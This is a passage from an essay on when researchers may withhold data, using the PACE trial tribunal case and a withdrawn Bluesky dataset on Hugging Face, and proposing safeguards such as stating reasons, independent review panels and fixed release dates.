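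Queen Mary University of London, which held the PACE trial data, refused several requests for information. In one case, described in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Freedom of information and unpublished data from a randomised controlled trial* (2013), it wanted to withhold data until it had published them in a peer-reviewed journal. In another, a tribunal let it withhold the minutes of the trial's committees to protect academic freedom, according to the ME Association's *‘Academic freedom’ overrides individual concerns in PACE Trial tribunal* (2013).

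In March 2014 Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, asked for anonymised results for each participant. The university refused again. Retraction Watch's *UK tribunal orders release of data from controversial chronic fatigue syndrome study* (2016) sets out several of its arguments. The university said that participants might be identified, that they had not agreed to publication, and that publicity might make them anxious, given the hostility that "certain groups" could show them. It also said that future patients might refuse to join trials. It had some evidence for this last point, because two participants had withdrawn their consent after an earlier disclosure of about 600 pages, which delayed the project by four months.

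It also argued that releasing the data would prejudice its own future publications, a claim to first use that it made alongside claims about harm to patients.

In October 2015 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the UK's freedom of information law, rejected these arguments and ordered the university to release the data (Information Commissioner's Office, *Queen Mary University of London*, 2015). The university appealed. The hearing took three days in April 2016, and the university had lawyers and witnesses (Eliot Smith, *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data*, 2016). Matthees had no lawyer. The tribunal dismissed the appeal that August.

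The tribunal examined the claim that participants could be identified from the data. CMS's *University ordered to disclose clinical trial data to a third party*, a law firm's summary, says that the requested data did not include sex or ethnicity. They were largely measurements that would be hard to reproduce exactly, such as how far someone walked in a test. Someone trying to identify participants would probably have needed help from a medical professional willing to break the law. Two of the three tribunal members accepted that identification was "an extremely remote possibility", and one did not.

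The tribunal found the claim about hostility less convincing. In passages that a reader copied beneath the Retraction Watch article, it called an expert witness's assessment of activists "grossly exaggerated". The only evidence of such behaviour was that somebody had heckled Trudie Chalder, one of the trial's leaders, at a seminar. Chalder accepted that people had said unpleasant things about the researchers but had not threatened them or the participants. *We wanted good science* (Riley, 2016) also quotes the tribunal as saying that the expert did not seem "entirely impartial", though Riley chairs a patients' charity that had campaigned for the data.

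Hostility in this field was real, however. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, wrote that someone had phoned his wife and told her "something horrible" would happen to him unless he changed his line on the illness. He still thought withholding the PACE data was a serious mistake. The police can investigate threats against an editor, but such threats are poor evidence that anyone would go to great lengths to identify an anonymous trial patient.

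The investigators' best argument was about consent. White (2016) and two other leaders of the trial said in *Releasing patient data from the PACE trial for chronic fatigue syndrome* that participants had never agreed to the public release of their data, and that few people might join trials if they had to agree to it. The tribunal replied that there can be no breach of confidence if nobody can tell whose data it is. That may be enough in law, but someone might object to strangers using her medical record even if they never learn her name, as some of the ABCD families did.

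White and his colleagues also said they had shared the data many times with researchers who signed a confidentiality agreement and wrote down their planned analysis beforehand. The tribunal noted who had not received the data, and Ward's report on the ruling quotes its comment on the university's "seeming reluctance" to engage with academics who the university thought wanted to challenge its findings.

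Outside judges sometimes sided with the university. In its *Decision notice* (2016), the Information Commissioner's Office accepted that the university could refuse a different request for data as vexatious, which roughly means that the request imposes an unjustified burden. The office reached the same conclusion about another PACE request in 2018, and an appeal failed. A university that faces a real campaign can therefore ask an outsider to confirm that the campaign is real.

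### What the PACE data showed

Matthees and six other critics reanalysed the data. The trial's protocol, published in 2007, had defined how much better a patient must get to count as improved or recovered, but the investigators later used other definitions. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018) applied the original definitions as closely as the released data allowed.

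| Outcome after a year | Cognitive behavioural therapy | Graded exercise | Specialist care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Improved, by the protocol | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Recovered, as published | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Recovered, by the protocol | 7% | 4% | 3% |

By the protocol's definition, twice as many patients improved with either therapy as without. The two sides disagree about whether the difference could be due to chance. If the therapies did nothing, a difference this large would arise about 1.5 per cent of the time for the talking therapy and 1 per cent for exercise. Researchers who make several comparisons usually require stronger evidence for each, since one may look impressive by chance. The simplest method divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons.

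The protocol listed six comparisons, which gives a significance threshold of about 0.8 per cent, and neither therapy passes. A later plan listed five, which gives 1 per cent, and exercise therapy only just passes. Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, say the right number is two, which gives 2.5 per cent, and both therapies pass comfortably.

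The change to the definition of recovery is harder to defend. Patients could join the trial only if they scored 65 or less out of 100 for physical function. The protocol required a score of 85 for recovery, but the published paper required only 60, so someone could get slightly worse and still meet that part of the definition.

Sharpe and colleagues replied that there is no agreed definition of recovery and that theirs gave rates closer to those in other studies and to their clinical experience. They said that the trial's oversight committees had approved the changes to the main outcomes before anyone analysed the data, and that other trials had found similar benefits. They also objected that the critics had left out one of the four groups of patients. This is only partly fair, because the critics included the group in their overall tests but didn't report its results separately. In *Sharpe,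 Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) answered that a protocol is a contract that researchers may not improve as they go.

The critics also pointed out that most of the benefit appeared in patients' own ratings, and patients knew which treatment they were getting. Sharpe and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain the benefit, because patients had found the third therapy just as credible and did no better on it.

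The data let people outside the trial see how much conclusions about the therapies depended on the definitions, but did not settle whether the therapies work. The investigators had already posted their own protocol-based improvement rates shortly after the order to release the data, and those rates agree with the critics' figures. In 2021 the body that advises the health service in England stopped recommending graded exercise for the illness, after reviewing much more evidence than this trial.

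The dispute doesn't prove that the university was hiding a weak result. Its worries about consent were reasonable, and it may have believed what it said about activists. But releasing the data had a real benefit, and there seems to be no public report of anyone identifying a participant from the file.

### A dataset withdrawn within hours

The PACE case took almost two and a half years from request to ruling, but in November 2024 a librarian at Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and AI models, had to decide in an evening whether to withdraw a dataset. He had published a million posts from the social network Bluesky for machine learning research. The posts were already public, and anyone could collect them through a feed Bluesky provides, but the file also included the accounts' identifiers. After the technology site 404 Media reported on it, many users protested. He removed the file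 within hours and apologised for violating principles of transparency and consent.

He had several reasons to withdraw the file. The users had not agreed to this use of their posts, and a copy might preserve things they later deleted. He was also receiving many angry messages, and his employer's reputation was at risk. The apology mentioned only the first of these reasons. It may well have been the main one, but he would have had a strong motive to withdraw the file even if the users' complaint had been weak.

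Withdrawing the data probably protected users very little. Within days other people had posted larger collections, one of almost 300 million posts, and some seem to have done so because of the protest. The protest gave him good evidence of what users wanted but almost none about how much harm the file would do. He could have learned what users wanted more calmly by asking them beforehand, and perhaps offered a way to opt out.

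### A harm that nobody can check

Queen Mary lost its case partly because it named the harms it feared, so the tribunal could ask how an intruder would identify a patient and what the activists had actually done. If the university had said only that someone might misuse the data in a way nobody had yet imagined, the tribunal would have had nothing to examine.

Nobody can refute a harm that hasn't been named, so researchers can cite unforeseen misuse to hide any other motive for withholding data. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 researchers refuse to share data, 60 because they fear real harm and 40 because they fear criticism. If all of them cite unforeseen misuse, a reader can only conclude that each has a 60 per cent chance of being sincere. If each had to name a harm to an outsider who accepted 90 per cent of the sincere claims and 20 per cent of the pretexts, the outsider would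 accept 54 sincere claims and 8 pretexts, so about 87 per cent of the accepted refusals would be sincere.

A researcher can count residual risk, including harms she can't name, without letting it justify any decision she likes. She should base her estimate on the kind of data she has and what happened to similar files, and use the same estimate when release would help her career. If she posts household data that supports her theory and withholds household data that doesn't, she is withholding it for some reason other than unforeseen misuse.

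The size of the estimated harm also matters. In the worked example, the residual harm was large enough to make controlled access better than full release, but it would have had to be almost seven times as large to make refusing everyone the best choice. A harm that nobody has named is therefore often a reason to share carefully, but much less often a reason to refuse an identifiable critic who is willing to work on an archive's computers.

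### Four safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to state the real reason for withholding data. "I want to publish a second paper first" is a respectable reason, and a colleague can then ask how long it will take. If a researcher finds a reason too embarrassing to state, it may be a poor one. She may still deceive herself, so she could also ask whether she would refuse a friend who asked for the same data. An institution can check this more reliably by recording every request, the answer and the reason, and requiring an explanation if allies received the data and critics didn't.

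Such a record would also let people check later whether the harm occurred. Clark and colleagues similarly propose asking scientists to forecast the harms of controversial research and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Hardly anyone has done this, though concern about harm already influences what some journals publish.

An outsider can judge a researcher's reason for withholding data better than she can, since she benefits from withholding it. Her own university is a poor judge because it shares her interest in avoiding embarrassment. A tribunal is independent but slow and expensive, and campaigners said that Queen Mary had spent more than £200,000 on legal fees. An archive or funder could appoint a small panel to decide within a month. The panel could also see confidential evidence, such as threatening letters, that she wouldn't want to publish.

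Sharing data with a critic under conditions answers most worries about participants. The critic signs a confidentiality agreement, works in a secure system and writes down the planned analysis first, to prevent trying one method after another until something embarrassing appears. Queen Mary University of London said it favoured this kind of access. However, whoever approves the plan can turn down the critic, so the researcher should be able to veto only the release of individual records, not the plan or what the critic publishes. The conditions also shouldn't require a university post, since Matthees, who co-wrote the reanalysis, was a patient.

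An end date works well when the reason for withholding data is first use or the effort involved. Twelve of the authors Wicherts contacted had promised to send data later, but nobody held them to a date. The electricity researcher could announce that the archive will open the readings to approved users in eighteen months, whether or not she has finished her paper. She should arrange this with the archive in advance, so that the readings open on schedule even if she does nothing.

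A fixed release date protects participants poorly because their records may become easier to identify as methods improve. Data withheld to protect them need a review date instead of an automatic release. Data withheld because of harassment also need a review, since harassment campaigns sometimes fade.

### When giving the reason does harm

Critics of these safeguards can fairly reply that giving the reason for withholding data is sometimes harmful. A researcher who explained exactly how someone could turn her file into a weapon would spread the hazard she wanted to contain. One who says publicly that she withheld data because of threats may teach the people threatening her that threats work. Giving the reason may also expose a third person, such as a student who fell ill and left the records in a mess.

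A researcher can usually give a review panel the full reason for withholding data in confidence and publish only a general statement, such as "withheld for the safety of individuals, reviewed by the archive, next review in June". Readers learn less this way and have to trust the panel, but they know that someone independent has heard the reason and when to ask again.

Even a general reason for withholding data can reveal something. If archives cited "security" only for the most dangerous files, attackers would know where to look. Archives could avoid this by using the same wording for every refusal that a panel has reviewed in confidence, including routine ones. This might make it easier to withhold data on a pretext, so the panel would have to be strict, and it should publish how many refusals it accepts and rejects each year.

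The electricity researcher shouldn't give a false reason for withholding her data because the true one is awkward. If she cites the risk of burglary when she is really worried about a mistake in her work, other researchers may lock up harmless files, and engineers will go on using the wrong result. She can disclose the burglary risk and her second paper without harming anyone. She should check the suspected mistake herself and publish a correction if she finds one.
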